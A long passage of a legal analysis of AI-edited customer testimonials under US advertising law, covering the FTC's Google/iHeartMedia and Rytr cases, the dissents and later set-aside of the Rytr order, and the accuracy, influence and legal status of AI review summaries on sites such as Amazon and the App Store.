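A translation replaces every word, so it can only be judged by its meaning. Section 255.1(b) does not mention translation. Unless readers know that a customer wrote in German, they may take the English version as her exact words, especially if it is in quotation marks. A short note such as "translated from German" avoids the problem. In its complaint against Google, the FTC similarly introduced its English version of a Spanish radio script as "an approximate translation".

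Small qualifiers are a particular risk in translation. A German who calls a pillow "ganz gut" usually means it is fairly good, but "ganz" can also mean "completely". Software that chose the wrong sense would exaggerate the customer's praise, even if nobody had asked it to.

Disclosures have to be translated as well. In one FTC example, a seller of a cholesterol product targets a foreign-language ad at people who don't understand English but leaves the disclosure of typical results in English. The agency considers that inadequate. Its staff also advise influencers who post in Spanish to disclose payments in Spanish. A seller who uses a translation tool on the testimonial but not on the disclosure would make the same mistake.

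People who watch a customer speak on video have more reason than readers of a printed quote to believe that she said those exact words in that order. Cutting her pauses changes little, but joining the start of one sentence to the end of another can make her appear to say something she never said.

Senja, which sells software for collecting and displaying testimonials, offers a tool that picks clips to match a prompt. Its example prompt, in *AI Testimonial Video Creator*, is "Highlight quotes about onboarding speed for enterprise buyers." A customer might praise the onboarding in one answer and explain in another that it was fast only because she had already used a similar product. A tool that selects by topic could easily take the first answer and miss the second. Senja also announced videos made from several clips and a function for editing the text of customer case studies before sharing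 them, in its release notes *Improved testimonial analysis, case study editing (and glow up!), and multiclip videos* (2025). A seller can use all of these features fairly, but only if it compares the result with the full recording or the original comment.

Under § 255.2(c), an ad that presents "actual consumers" should use them in both the sound and the picture, or clearly disclose that it hasn't. If the seller dubbed footage of Denise with an AI-generated German voice, it would probably need to tell viewers that the voice was not hers, even if the translation was accurate.

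### Scripted praise for an unseen phone

An AI editor changes what a customer said, whereas in the Google and iHeartMedia case the advertiser supplied the words and paid people to say them.

Google began the campaign for its Pixel 4 phone in October 2019. It paid iHeartMedia, the largest owner of US radio stations, more than $2.6 million to have presenters record and broadcast endorsements, and spent almost $2 million on ads with eleven smaller networks. These figures come from the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Google LLC and iHeartMedia, Inc*, issued on 8 February 2023. Google supplied the scripts. In the English one, the presenter said, "It's my favorite phone camera out there, especially in low light," and described photographing a son's football game. In the Spanish one, the presenter described filming a daughter's school play from the last row.

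Employees at iHeartMedia objected. One told Google's media buyer that the company could not require presenters to say "I" about a phone they had not used, and that some stations might reword the script to avoid it. The buyer relayed Google's answer that the phone was not yet in shops, and that shipping it to everyone would take more than a week and mean lost airtime. Forty-three iHeartMedia presenters then recorded the ads without owning or regularly using the phone. When Google ordered more ads in January 2020, iHeartMedia asked again. Google provided five phones, one for each city, and another 25 presenters recorded ads without having one of their own.

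Google's buyer had also agreed to let presenters adapt the script to their own children and hobbies. This made the ads sound more personal, but the experience they described had not happened. A seller could now use a language model to produce the same kind of variation for every customer on its mailing list.

The FTC charged that the ads falsely conveyed that the presenters owned or regularly used the phone, and that they had taken pictures with it at night. It did not allege that the camera was bad, so describing the product accurately was no defence for misrepresenting the speaker's experience.

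Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the charges. The FTC counted nearly 29,000 airings across all the networks. Its orders bar Google from misrepresenting endorsers' use of certain products and bar iHeartMedia from doing so for any consumer product or service. The $9.4 million financial penalty came from separate judgments that seven states obtained. The commissioners approved the final orders 4–0, according to the FTC.

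FTC staff now expect a business to have a reasonable basis before it writes a testimonial for someone. When a business edits a customer's comment, the original usually supplies that basis, but a five-star rating with no text gives it almost nothing to work from. A pillow seller could not reasonably draft "my neck is less stiff" for a customer who left only a rating, because she might have bought the pillow for a guest room.

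### What the customer's approval settles

Suppose the seller emails the AI version to Denise and she replies, "Fine by me." If the email makes clear how the seller will use her name, her reply can serve as consent. By replying, she can also adopt an opinion she didn't write. FTC staff see nothing inherently wrong with influencers publishing posts that a brand wrote for them, as long as the posts are truthful. If Denise reads "I'd buy it again in a heartbeat" and sincerely agrees, the sentence expresses her honest opinion, but an ad that called it her own words would still be false.

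Denise's approval does not make a claim about her neck true. The radio presenters did more than approve their scripts. They read them aloud for extra pay, and the claims were still false. Denise's original comment also gives the seller reason to doubt a casual "fine". The seller would learn more by asking whether her pain has gone completely than whether she likes the draft. If she says it has gone since she wrote the comment, the seller can use the stronger claim but should also correct "three weeks".

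Denise also can't vouch for other buyers. The seller still needs evidence that the pillow works and, if her result is unusual, must disclose the typical result. When the FTC revised the Guides, it explained that an advertiser can be liable for a truthful statement of atypical results even if the person who made the statement is not.

According to FTC staff, a seller who pays a customer for permission to quote her need not disclose the payment if she had no reason to expect a benefit when she commented. That reasoning does not extend to a seller who offers Denise a gift card for approving a more enthusiastic draft, because the offer may have influenced her to agree to the new words. If her comment is a published review, the seller may ask her to add an update, but asking her to replace a negative review could mislead readers. Paying her to change a truthful negative review may itself violate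 the FTC Act, according to staff guidance on the 2024 rule.

Approval can also go out of date. If the ad suggests that Denise uses the pillow now, the seller may run it only while it has good reason to believe she still does. In one FTC example, a paint maker that changes its formula must ask a contractor who endorsed the old paint whether he would use and recommend the new formula. A pillow maker that switched to a new foam would be wise to ask Denise the same question.

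### How strict should the test be?

Some people would judge a testimonial only by whether the experience is true. If Denise's neck really is a bit less stiff, it wouldn't matter to them whether she, a copywriter or a machine chose the words. The 2024 rule takes roughly this approach. Fairness is also a good argument for it, since people who write badly, or in a second language, have experiences as useful to buyers as anyone else's. *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz on the FTC's case against an AI review-writing tool, compares a writing assistant to "a good editor" and raises the question of whether a tool that rephrased without inventing details would be a problem.

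This view works well for facts but badly for strength of feeling. A seller could keep every fact in Denise's comment and change only "would probably buy again" to "I'd buy it again in a heartbeat". Buyers would then get an accurate account of her neck but think she likes the pillow more than she does. That may affect their decision, because a customer's overall verdict reflects things she did not mention. The Guides protect opinion as well as experience to cover this kind of case.

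A stricter view is that the words themselves must be the customer's. Supporting the FTC's proposed rule, Laura Smith of Truth in Advertising wrote that people have the right to assume reviews come from genuine consumers, "not bots, imitators, generative AI or the businesses themselves". Wording also carries information, such as Denise's hesitation, and Chen and Chen found that AI polishing weakened such signals of tone. Sellers know that real quotations persuade. Senja tells its users that marketing copy "lands stronger when you back it up with the actual quotes". A ban on changing words would also be simple to enforce, since anyone with both texts could compare them.

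But this standard would prohibit harmless edits such as translation and corrected spelling. It would also do little about some harmful ones, such as the shortened version of Denise's comment, which uses her words almost exactly but drops her complaint. Smith was also responding to fake reviews, so the statement supports a ban on invented customers more directly than a ban on fixing a real customer's grammar.

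A third proposal would let sellers edit testimonials but require them to disclose any use of AI. Readers cannot see an edit, and a label costs almost nothing and would let buyers decide how far to discount the testimonial. The FTC already relies on disclosure when an advertiser has paid an endorser.

Readers cannot tell what changed from a label that names the tool. "Edited with AI" would be equally true of the corrected and intensified versions, and a human copywriter could write the intensified one without any label. If sellers had to label every corrected comma, readers would probably start ignoring the labels. *AI Influencers and Liability* (2026), a guide for marketing agencies by the law firm Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass, makes a more useful distinction between ordinary AI help with advertising copy and higher-risk uses such as fake testimonials and cloned voices.

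A label also could not fix the intensified version. Under the Guides, nothing else in an ad should contradict a disclosure, and "My neck pain is gone!" would contradict any honest note about what Denise wrote. The FTC's tests of "Results not typical" give further reason to doubt that a general warning makes readers discount a vivid claim.

Disclosure is more useful when it describes the change. Readers who see "translated from German" or "paraphrased" know not to treat the wording as exact, which is all they need to know if the edit is faithful. "Shortened" is less helpful because Denise's readers still wouldn't know about the smell, which the seller could disclose by leaving in one more sentence.

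## Rytr: a tool that drafts reviews

In September 2024, the FTC brought its only case about an AI review-writing tool, accusing Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of giving subscribers the means to produce fake reviews. The software could draft a review from little more than a product name, whereas every version of Denise's comment began with something she had written. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling such tools. A year after finalising the ban, the FTC withdrew it and said that its complaint had not described a violation of the law.

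### What users typed and what came out

Rytr's assistant offered 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and story plots. In April 2021 the company added one called "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user chose a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "worried" and a level of creativity, then typed a few keywords or a title. The software returned up to three reviews, which the user could copy and post elsewhere. A limited version was free, and unlimited text cost $29 a month.

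The FTC gave four examples of what users entered as the name and title of a review, and what the software wrote:

| What the user typed | What the software added |
|---|---|
| "Gucci GG Canvas Messenger Bag Replica Red 449172", in both fields | The bag holds 8 litres and has a hard shell that resists scratches |
| "this product" and "dog shampoo" | The reviewer has a dog, which now sheds less and has a shinier coat |
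| "this roofing contractor" and "roof damage repair" | The contractor charged a fair price, surveyed the property and handled the insurance paperwork |
| "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection" | The reviewer is a roofer and has used the company for over two years |

The FTC's case depended on these additions. The agency alleged that the reviews contained "specific, often material details that have no relation to the user's input" and would therefore almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. Some details probably didn't even fit the product, since a canvas bag is unlikely to have a hard shell.

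The agency also counted 630 subscribers who had each generated more than 100 reviews, including 114 with more than 1,000 and 24 with more than 10,000. One subscriber produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or about 1,260 a day. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. A third requested hundreds of reviews for garage door repair companies in 13 named cities, and hundreds more for inputs such as "this garage door repair company", which would suit any business in the trade. A fourth had signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business whose name matched the address.

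These figures show that some subscribers were not using the feature to describe their own purchases. The FTC did not say how many people had used it in total, so it is unclear whether bulk generation was typical.

### The charges and the ban

The FTC brought two charges under Section 5, neither of which accused Rytr of misleading its own subscribers. The first was that Rytr gave others the means to deceive, for which a supplier can be liable under the doctrine of means and instrumentalities. The second was unfairness, which requires weighing injury to consumers against any benefits. The FTC argued that fake reviews would waste shoppers' money and take sales from honest competitors, and that the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use". The case was one of five in a sweep the agency called Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

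The commissioners approved the complaint by three votes to two, with both Republicans against. They split the same way on 16 December 2024, when they finalised the settlement after public comment. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rytr for 20 years from selling or promoting any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or advertised as doing so. Rytr neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order did not require it to pay anything.

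The ban did not cover Rytr's other writing tools. A subscriber could presumably have used one of them to generate a review, as long as Rytr didn't promote it for that purpose. Three consumer groups wanted the FTC to also make companies restrict output when a prompt is clearly meant to break the law, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024). The agency declined to add this to the order.

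The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to cover tools that "manipulate" reviews as well as those that generate them. The FTC (2024) replied in its letters to commenters that the existing definition was broad enough, but did not say whether the definition would cover software that only rewrites what a real customer said.

Industry groups objected to the case. TechNet, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, argued that its logic would also expose makers of word processors and graphics editors to liability, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*. The FTC replied that it had not concluded that a company breaks the law by "simply offering review generation services". It pointed to the combination of minimal input, unlimited output and subscribers who had generated thousands of reviews.

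### The dissents

The two Republican commissioners wrote separate dissents, and each joined the other's. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) addresses the means and instrumentalities charge. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a manufacturer that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The retailers knew the labels were false but shoppers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible for giving the retailers the means to defraud shoppers.

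Ferguson argued that the FTC had traditionally applied the doctrine to only two kinds of supplier. Some sold products that were inherently deceptive or had no lawful purpose, such as mislabelled art or punch boards for illegal lotteries. Others supplied false statements for others to repeat to consumers, as the organisers of pyramid schemes do. Rytr had made no statement to consumers, and its tool could help a customer write an honest review.

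For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, Ferguson would have required the FTC to show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would use it to break the law. He cited Waltham Watch, a clockmaker that licensed its trademark to another company and did nothing even though it knew the licensee was using the trademark to deceive buyers. He wrote that without a knowledge requirement, the makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be liable too.

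The FTC had accepted much the same point earlier in 2024. It dropped a means and instrumentalities provision from a rule against impersonating businesses and government after commenters warned that it would cover unwitting suppliers. It then proposed a new version limited to suppliers who knew or had reason to know about the impersonation. This strongly supports Ferguson's position. His comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil doesn't supply details such as the shinier coat and the reduced shedding.

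Ferguson also thought regulating AI in this way was premature and threatened free speech, since the tool helped people write. But he conceded he might have voted for the complaint if the tool had no reasonable use except deception. Much of his disagreement with the majority was therefore about a factual question, whether real customers would use the feature to draft honest reviews.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that users would read Rytr's drafts before posting them. In her view, the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews. She asked why Rytr offered up to three versions to compare if it expected people to post its text without reading it. She also saw value in incorrect details. A dog owner who reads a draft claiming that a shampoo reduced shedding might remember that her dog now sheds more, and warn other buyers about something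 she would otherwise have left out.

Holyoak found the evidence of injury speculative because the FTC had not identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted. She also considered the ban too broad because it prohibited both honest and dishonest uses of a drafting tool. The ban had little immediate effect on Rytr, which had already stopped offering the feature by the time she wrote.

### Why the FTC set the order aside

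By December 2025, Ferguson was chairman and Mark Meador was the only other commissioner. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, had told the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the two commissioners voted 2–0 to cancel the ban, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the conduct alleged in the 2024 complaint would not have amounted to a violation even if every allegation were true, and did not rely on any change in the facts.

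The order lists three situations in which the FTC or the courts have held a supplier liable for providing the means and instrumentalities of deception. The commissioners found that Rytr fit none of them. The list may not be complete, since the order refers to "at least" three, but Reed Smith expects companies under investigation to use it as a guide to resisting such charges.

**The supplier provides deceptive marketing material that sellers then use.** The commissioners wrote that nobody had alleged that Rytr itself created such material, only that its customers might have used its tool to do so. This is hard to reconcile with the FTC's 2024 complaint, which alleged under the unfairness charge that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews". The commissioners didn't explain the difference. They may have regarded the subscriber as the author, as Holyoak did when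 she stressed that users chose the tone and decided what to post. But the subscriber who typed "dog shampoo" didn't supply the details about shedding.

A product is not inherently deceptive if it has a legitimate use that benefits consumers, and the commissioners found such a use in "an editable first draft of a review". They added that the FTC had acknowledged this use in its complaint, but the paragraph they cited does not mention drafts or editing. It describes software that produces "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", which the FTC had meant as an accusation. The idea of an editable draft comes from the dissents. It may be a sound reason to reject the charge, but the 2024 majority had not conceded it.

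**The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law.** The commissioners acknowledged that Rytr's records showed subscribers generating hundreds or thousands of reviews. But the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone was using these reviews to deceive, or even that anyone had published them.

This last finding is the most persuasive, though the commissioners did not discuss the subscriber whose email address matched the business under review. A company that noticed such an account would have good reason to ask questions, but the complaint does not say that anyone at Rytr noticed it before the FTC examined the records.

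In comments on the proposed settlement, Consumer Reports (2024) argued that Rytr must have understood what its software was for. The argument relied on a 1999 FTC statement about Shell Oil, under which a company need only have reason to expect that consumers may be deceived. But the FTC wrote that statement about companies that originate a false claim and pass it on, so it supports the argument only if Rytr, and not the subscriber, counts as the source of the review.

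The commissioners rejected the unfairness charge for similar reasons. They found no adequate allegation that the feature had injured consumers or was likely to, and no evidence for the claim that it had almost no legitimate use. They counted its speed and ease of use as benefits.

### Would the reviews have been false?

The majority's argument about invented details works well for the examples in the complaint. A person who posts that she is a roofer with two years' experience of a company is lying unless that is true. Consumer Reports pointed out that an honest customer would have to replace most of the draft with her own details, which leaves little reason to generate it. It also found an archived page on which Rytr described a four-step process for making a review that did not include editing.

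But all four examples involve very short inputs. Consumer Reports wrote that users could not add their own details at all, but the FTC's complaint described a form that accepted keywords and phrases. Denise could perhaps have typed "neck a bit less stiff, chemical smell at first". The FTC gave no example of what the tool did with an input like that. If it kept to her facts, she would have had a useful draft. If it added a husband who also loved the pillow, the majority's case would have been much stronger, because the tool would have been falsifying reviews by people who were trying to be honest.

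Rytr's marketing is some evidence of who used it. Truth in Advertising (2024) noted that Rytr appeared to promote its service to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs, and argued that consumers have no financial reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews. The free version weakens this argument for someone with a single product to review, but not for subscribers who generated thousands of reviews. One subscriber generated 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month, far too many to describe one person's own purchases.

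The dissenters replied that none of these texts had been shown to reach a shopper. That does not settle the legal question, because the unfairness test also covers injury that is only likely. The lack of an example also does not prove that nobody posted the reviews. Still, the agency had the text of some of them and could have searched for matches online. It did not say whether it had tried. Even a few matches from the garage door or moving accounts would have answered the dissenters' simplest objection and made the drafting explanation much harder to believe for those users.

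Some of the reviews could have been generated for innocent reasons. A web designer might want dummy reviews to fill a page layout, and the handbag text reads more like a product description than a customer's story. But such reasons seem unlikely to account for 83,000 reviews of moving companies. The complaint gave strong grounds for suspecting particular subscribers, but it was weaker evidence that the feature had no honest users.

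A narrower case might have avoided this problem. Consumer Reports argued that Rytr should have limited how many reviews one user could generate for the same product and looked for signs of abuse. It cited a suit the FTC won against Qchex, an online service that let customers create cheques on any bank account without adequately checking that they controlled it. The FTC did not have to prove that nobody used Qchex honestly. On this approach, Rytr's fault would have been its lack of safeguards, and the remedy could have been a cap on output. The commissioners did not discuss Qchex when they set the order aside. The comparison is imperfect because an unauthorised cheque takes money directly from its victim, while a fake review does harm only if someone posts it and a shopper relies on it.

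### After the reversal

The day after the decision, the Consumer Federation of America issued its *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025). Ben Winters, its director of AI and privacy, called the decision "a green light for scammers". He said the FTC was telling Americans that mass-produced fake reviews were acceptable if a technology company made them with AI.

The order does not go that far, since anyone who posts a fake review is as liable as before. But Winters has a point about prevention. A toolmaker can see that one account has requested thousands of reviews, while a shopper who reads one of them cannot tell where it came from. If toolmakers have little legal reason to check such accounts, the FTC has to find the fake reviews after they are published.

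The original ban may not have prevented much. In 2024, Consumer Reports asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington, and it wrote them all, praising particular dishes and the decor. Anyone who lost access to Rytr's feature could have done the same. Consumer Reports thought general chatbots should have some safeguards against this, but accepted that the legal balance was different for them because they have many legitimate uses and their makers cannot easily anticipate every abuse.

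Toolmakers can still be liable in the situations the FTC listed. A company that sells finished testimonials from invented customers would be supplying deceptive marketing material. One that learns a client is publishing fabricated praise and keeps generating it would resemble Waltham Watch. The maker of a tool that rewrites or shortens real comments is much harder to hold liable, because the tool has an obvious honest use. Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it brings unfairness charges over AI products with both lawful and unlawful uses (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). No court has ruled on either of the FTC's positions, and a later Commission could return to the first.

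The FTC's cancellation of the Rytr order does not help a business that publishes what the software writes. According to Reed Smith, the agency announced its ten warning letters about reviews roughly half an hour after the cancellation. Ferguson had written in his dissent that the law should punish people who lie with generative AI just as it would if they had used "quill and parchment". A shampoo seller who posted the dog owner's review as a real customer's would be liable under Section 5 and § 465.2, whatever the software's maker had done.

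A seller whose marketing staff generate reviews could not rely on Rytr's defence that it produces drafts for users to correct. That defence depends on the user having tried the product and being able to fix the draft's mistakes from memory. A marketing employee who types "dog shampoo" into the tool has no experience with the shampoo to draw on, so editing the draft cannot make the review true.

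## AI summaries of many reviews on shopping sites

A popular product can have thousands of genuine reviews, and hardly anyone will read them all, so some shopping sites now use language models to condense them into a paragraph. Unlike the reviews Rytr's software wrote without any customer's account to work from, these summaries may be based entirely on what real customers said. But no customer wrote the summary itself. US review law is hard to apply here because it mostly concerns what some person, real or invented, appears to have said.

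### From thousands of reviews to one paragraph

Amazon announced its AI review summaries in August 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and at first showed them only to some US shoppers on mobile devices. In the previous year, 125 million customers had left nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings, Amazon said. Its system works roughly like this:

1. **Input.** The model uses written reviews from verified purchases, meaning that Amazon has a record of the sale. A star rating without text gives it nothing to summarise.
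2. **Filtering.** Other software looks for signs of fake reviews, such as links between accounts, unusual sign-ins and a suspicious review history. Human investigators also look for fakes.
3. **Selection.** The model picks out the features and opinions that reviewers mention often. A product needs a minimum number of reviews, and several customers must share an opinion before it appears, according to eComEngine (2023), a company that sells software to Amazon merchants.
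4. **Output.** Shoppers see a short paragraph on the product page. They can also tap an attribute, such as "ease of use", to find the reviews that mention it.
5. **Label.** The paragraph opens with "Customers say" and ends with "Generated from the text of customer reviews", as Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, describe it.

The purchase check keeps out people who never bought the item, but a dishonest seller can get round it by secretly refunding buyers who praise the product. The summary may also reflect a different group of customers than the star average does, since many people leave a rating without writing a review.

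A detail probably doesn't have to come from several customers to appear in a summary. Wang and colleagues reproduce a summary of camera reviews, based on one they collected in spring 2025, that includes an observation from "one customer". Shoppers can't tell from the summary why the model included that customer's observation.

Apple introduced review summaries in its App Store in 2025 and has described how it produces them. A model first breaks each review into short statements, each with one topic and one sentiment. The system groups these statements by topic and chooses topics partly by how often reviewers raise them. It also checks that the chosen statements are consistent with the app's overall rating. Another model then writes a summary of 100 to 300 characters. Apple asked human raters to judge thousands of sample summaries, including whether the reviews supported them.

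Under Apple's method, Denise's comment about her pillow might become "reduces neck stiffness" and "smells of chemicals at first". Her "a bit" could easily disappear before the summary is written. The check against the overall rating should prevent a glowing summary of an app that most people dislike, but it would not catch this omission.

In May 2025, Amazon began testing spoken product summaries of about two minutes each, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). A shopper taps "Hear the highlights" and listens to what Amazon calls "AI-powered shopping experts" discussing the product. A language model writes their script from Amazon's catalogue, customer reviews and material from the web. Because sellers supply much of the catalogue text, a listener who hears that a pillow relieves neck pain can't tell whether customers reported this or the manufacturer claimed it. Calling the voices "experts"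 also implies that they have relevant expertise. Under the Endorsement Guides, anyone an ad presents as an expert should have that expertise.

Shoppers can also ask Amazon's chatbot, called Rufus until May 2026 and now Alexa for Shopping, about a product. Amazon says more than 400 million people used it in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). A chatbot's answers are harder to audit than a paragraph on a product page because someone who asks "Does it smell?" may get a different account of the same reviews from someone who asks "Is it comfortable?", and the manufacturer may never see either answer.

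### Do the summaries reflect the reviews?

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compares the tone of summaries by four models with that of the original Amazon reviews and news interviews. Llama models and GPT-3.5 changed the framing, for example from positive to neutral, in 14.5% to 16% of cases. Phi-3-mini, a small model, did so in 34.5%.

For the Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6.2% to 7.4% of the Llama and GPT-3.5 summaries and 21.2% of Phi-3-mini's. The models were more likely to tone down praise than to exaggerate it, at least when they weren't asked to promote a product. Their choice of content also depended on its position in the text, so a site that feeds in its "most helpful" reviews first might get a different summary from one that starts with the newest.

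These models are now old, and a shopping site's own system may do better. The test would also miss some serious errors. For example, if 90% of customers like a pillow and 10% find that it smells, a summary that mentions only comfort has the right overall sentiment but leaves out a complaint many buyers would want to know about.

Some sellers have had the opposite complaint. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that Amazon's summaries sometimes overemphasised criticism. One summary of tennis balls mentioned their smell, though only a handful of several thousand reviews had done so. Such examples don't show how often this happened, but they do show why it is hard to decide what belongs in a summary. A rule that includes only common themes would have left out the smell of the tennis balls, but it would also leave out, say, three reports of a pillow causing a severe rash, which most buyers would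 consider more important than a hundred comments about its colour.

AI summaries can also hide disagreement among customers. *Retrieval-augmented generation must move beyond factual grounding to represent diverse opinions* (Aduri, 2026) is a position paper on Amazon's research site about AI systems that look up documents and answer from them. Aduri argues that these systems are built to find a correct answer and neglect the variation inherent in opinions. If half of a pillow's buyers find it too firm and half find it too soft, "medium firmness" would be a poor summary. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led people to see polarised social media discussions as balanced.

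Evidence about Amazon's chatbot is more recent but less specific. In a November 2026 story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*, Reuters reported on an internal Amazon document that described the company's AI search agent as often inaccurate. Le Recul's *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix*, a French test of the chatbot, quotes the document as adding that customers lack the expertise to detect the errors. Amazon replied that the document was a draft and that the company's own data showed accuracy of about 97% worldwide.

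Both assessments cover the chatbot's answers in general, including answers to technical questions such as whether two products are compatible, and neither gives an error rate for review summaries. Even at 97% accuracy, if each of 400 million users asked one question, about 12 million would get a wrong answer.

### How much a summary changes a buyer's mind

Wang and colleagues tested how Amazon's summaries influenced 278 people in the United States. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy four products: a camera, a dog leash, a baby's changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they first saw the title, picture and description from Amazon. They then saw either an AI summary or four customer reviews, followed by the other. After each stage, they rated their opinion of the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

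The researchers made positive and negative versions of real summaries by reversing the judgments in them. For example, "fast" autofocus became "slow". The structure and the features mentioned stayed the same, so the researchers could compare the effects of praise and criticism without changing the subject. The reviews were genuine, and each set was either all favourable (four or five stars) or all unfavourable (one or two stars).

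On average, a summary moved people's opinion of the product by 0.64 points in the direction of the summary, and their intention to buy by 0.61. But order and tone made a large difference. The researchers' estimates imply these shifts in opinion for someone with an average prior rating:

| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.3 points up | 1.5 points down |
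| After the reviews | 0.2 points up | 0.6 points down |

Praise may have had less effect than criticism partly because the seller's description had probably already given people a fairly good opinion of the product, which left little room for improvement on a five-point scale.

Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people saw them first or second. When a summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews had more influence. Participants ranked the reviews more helpful. The researchers concluded that people often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

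The experiment measured stated intentions rather than actual spending. Its summaries were entirely positive or entirely negative, while a real one may mention both good and bad points. Still, the summaries had the most influence when participants saw them before the reviews, and Amazon promotes its own as a way to learn what customers think "before reading through the reviews". Participants had to look at the reviews afterwards, which a shopper in a hurry may never do.

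This is useful evidence of materiality for the FTC because it shows that a summary's content can affect a decision to buy. It also suggests that an unfairly negative summary may harm the manufacturer more than an unfairly positive one harms a shopper's judgment. The experiment did not test a summary that mentions a product's strengths but omits one serious fault.

### Review, testimonial or neither

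A summary probably isn't a consumer review. Nobody submitted the "Customers say" paragraph, and its wording tells readers that it describes a group.

The hosting exemption therefore does not cover the AI summary. The ban on false reviews in § 465.2 does not cover it either, even if the retailer's model made up an opinion and presented it as common among reviewers.

Adding a summary could also raise doubts about whether the exemption still covers the customer reviews below it. FTC staff say the exemption is for a business "doing nothing more than hosting consumer reviews", and a site that writes summaries is doing more than that. But staff also accept that a site can combine star ratings without losing the exemption. The reviews still appear because customers submitted them, so it would be odd for the site to become liable for them just because it also summarised them.

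Whether a summary is a testimonial depends on how the seller uses it. A retailer can argue that a summary is information about its reviews rather than advertising, particularly if it shows summaries for every product and includes complaints in them. A pillow manufacturer that copies only the sentence "Customers say it eases stiff necks" into an ad has a much weaker argument.

The Endorsement Guides are broader than the rule here because they allow an endorser to be a group. The manufacturer would be using its customers' collective endorsement, and would need evidence that the pillow eases stiff necks. It couldn't rely on the summary as that evidence, just as it couldn't rely on one customer's word.

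Section 5 applies even if a summary is neither a review nor a testimonial. "Customers say" is an express claim about what customers have said, and the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers. If no reviewer said that a pillow stays cool, a summary that attributes this opinion to customers is false even if the pillow does stay cool. The FTC would not have to prove that the retailer meant to mislead anyone. A rare mistake on an obscure product might not be worth a case, but a retailer that kept using its system after learning that it regularly invented opinions would be in a much worse position.

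### Whether Section 230 protects the site

Section 230 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a site can lose protection for text it only partly created. For AI summaries, the question is whether the information still comes from customers after the site's model has rewritten it.

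The best comparison for sites is *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), in which a locksmith sued Yelp over a critical review and the star rating displayed with it. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Yelp had not created the content by turning users' ratings into an overall score. A retailer could argue that an AI summary does the same with written reviews. It could also point out that Section 230 expressly covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and that a summary is a digest.

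But that phrase describes who can claim protection, not whether a particular sentence is someone else's information. An average of star ratings is also calculated directly from the ratings, whereas a model generates new wording and can add a claim that appears in none of the reviews.

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the distinction in February 2023, during oral argument at the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He suggested that an AI system can generate content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting, and that Section 230 would not protect such content. His remark was not a ruling, and either side in a dispute over summaries could cite it, since a faithful summary is arguably a digest and an invented complaint is not.

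The same appeals court had earlier set a more practical test in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), holding that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Suppose several customers falsely write that a pillow contains a banned chemical, and the summary accurately reports their accusation. If the manufacturer sued for defamation, the retailer would have a reasonable claim to protection because the falsehood came from the customers. But if the customers wrote only that the pillow "smells of chemicals" and the model turned this into "contains toxic chemicals", the site's software would have supplied the defamatory part.

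Section 230 is less helpful to a retailer accused of misrepresenting its reviews. The retailer, not any customer, makes the statement about what customers in general say, and if that statement is wrong, the error is the retailer's or its software's. Section 230 would therefore matter more in a manufacturer's suit over a damaging accusation than in an FTC case about a summary that misreports what customers wrote.

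### When complaints disappear

A retailer could also mislead shoppers with a summary that leaves out complaints. Section 465.7(b), the 2024 rule's provision on suppressed reviews, would usually not apply. It covers a business that withholds negative reviews while implying that it shows most or all of its reviews, and shoppers can usually still read the omitted complaints in the reviews below the summary.

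The FTC's case against Fashion Nova, a clothing retailer, is closer to what the provision covers. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $4.2 million over the allegation that it had automatically published four- and five-star reviews and held back hundreds of thousands of lower ones, which shoppers could not have found by scrolling further down the page. The FTC relied on Section 5 because the rule did not yet exist.

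The result for an AI summary depends on what the business does with the reviews as well as what the model writes:

| What the business does | Suppression under § 465.7(b)? | Deception under Section 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all reviews, but the summary omits a rare and minor complaint | No | Unlikely |
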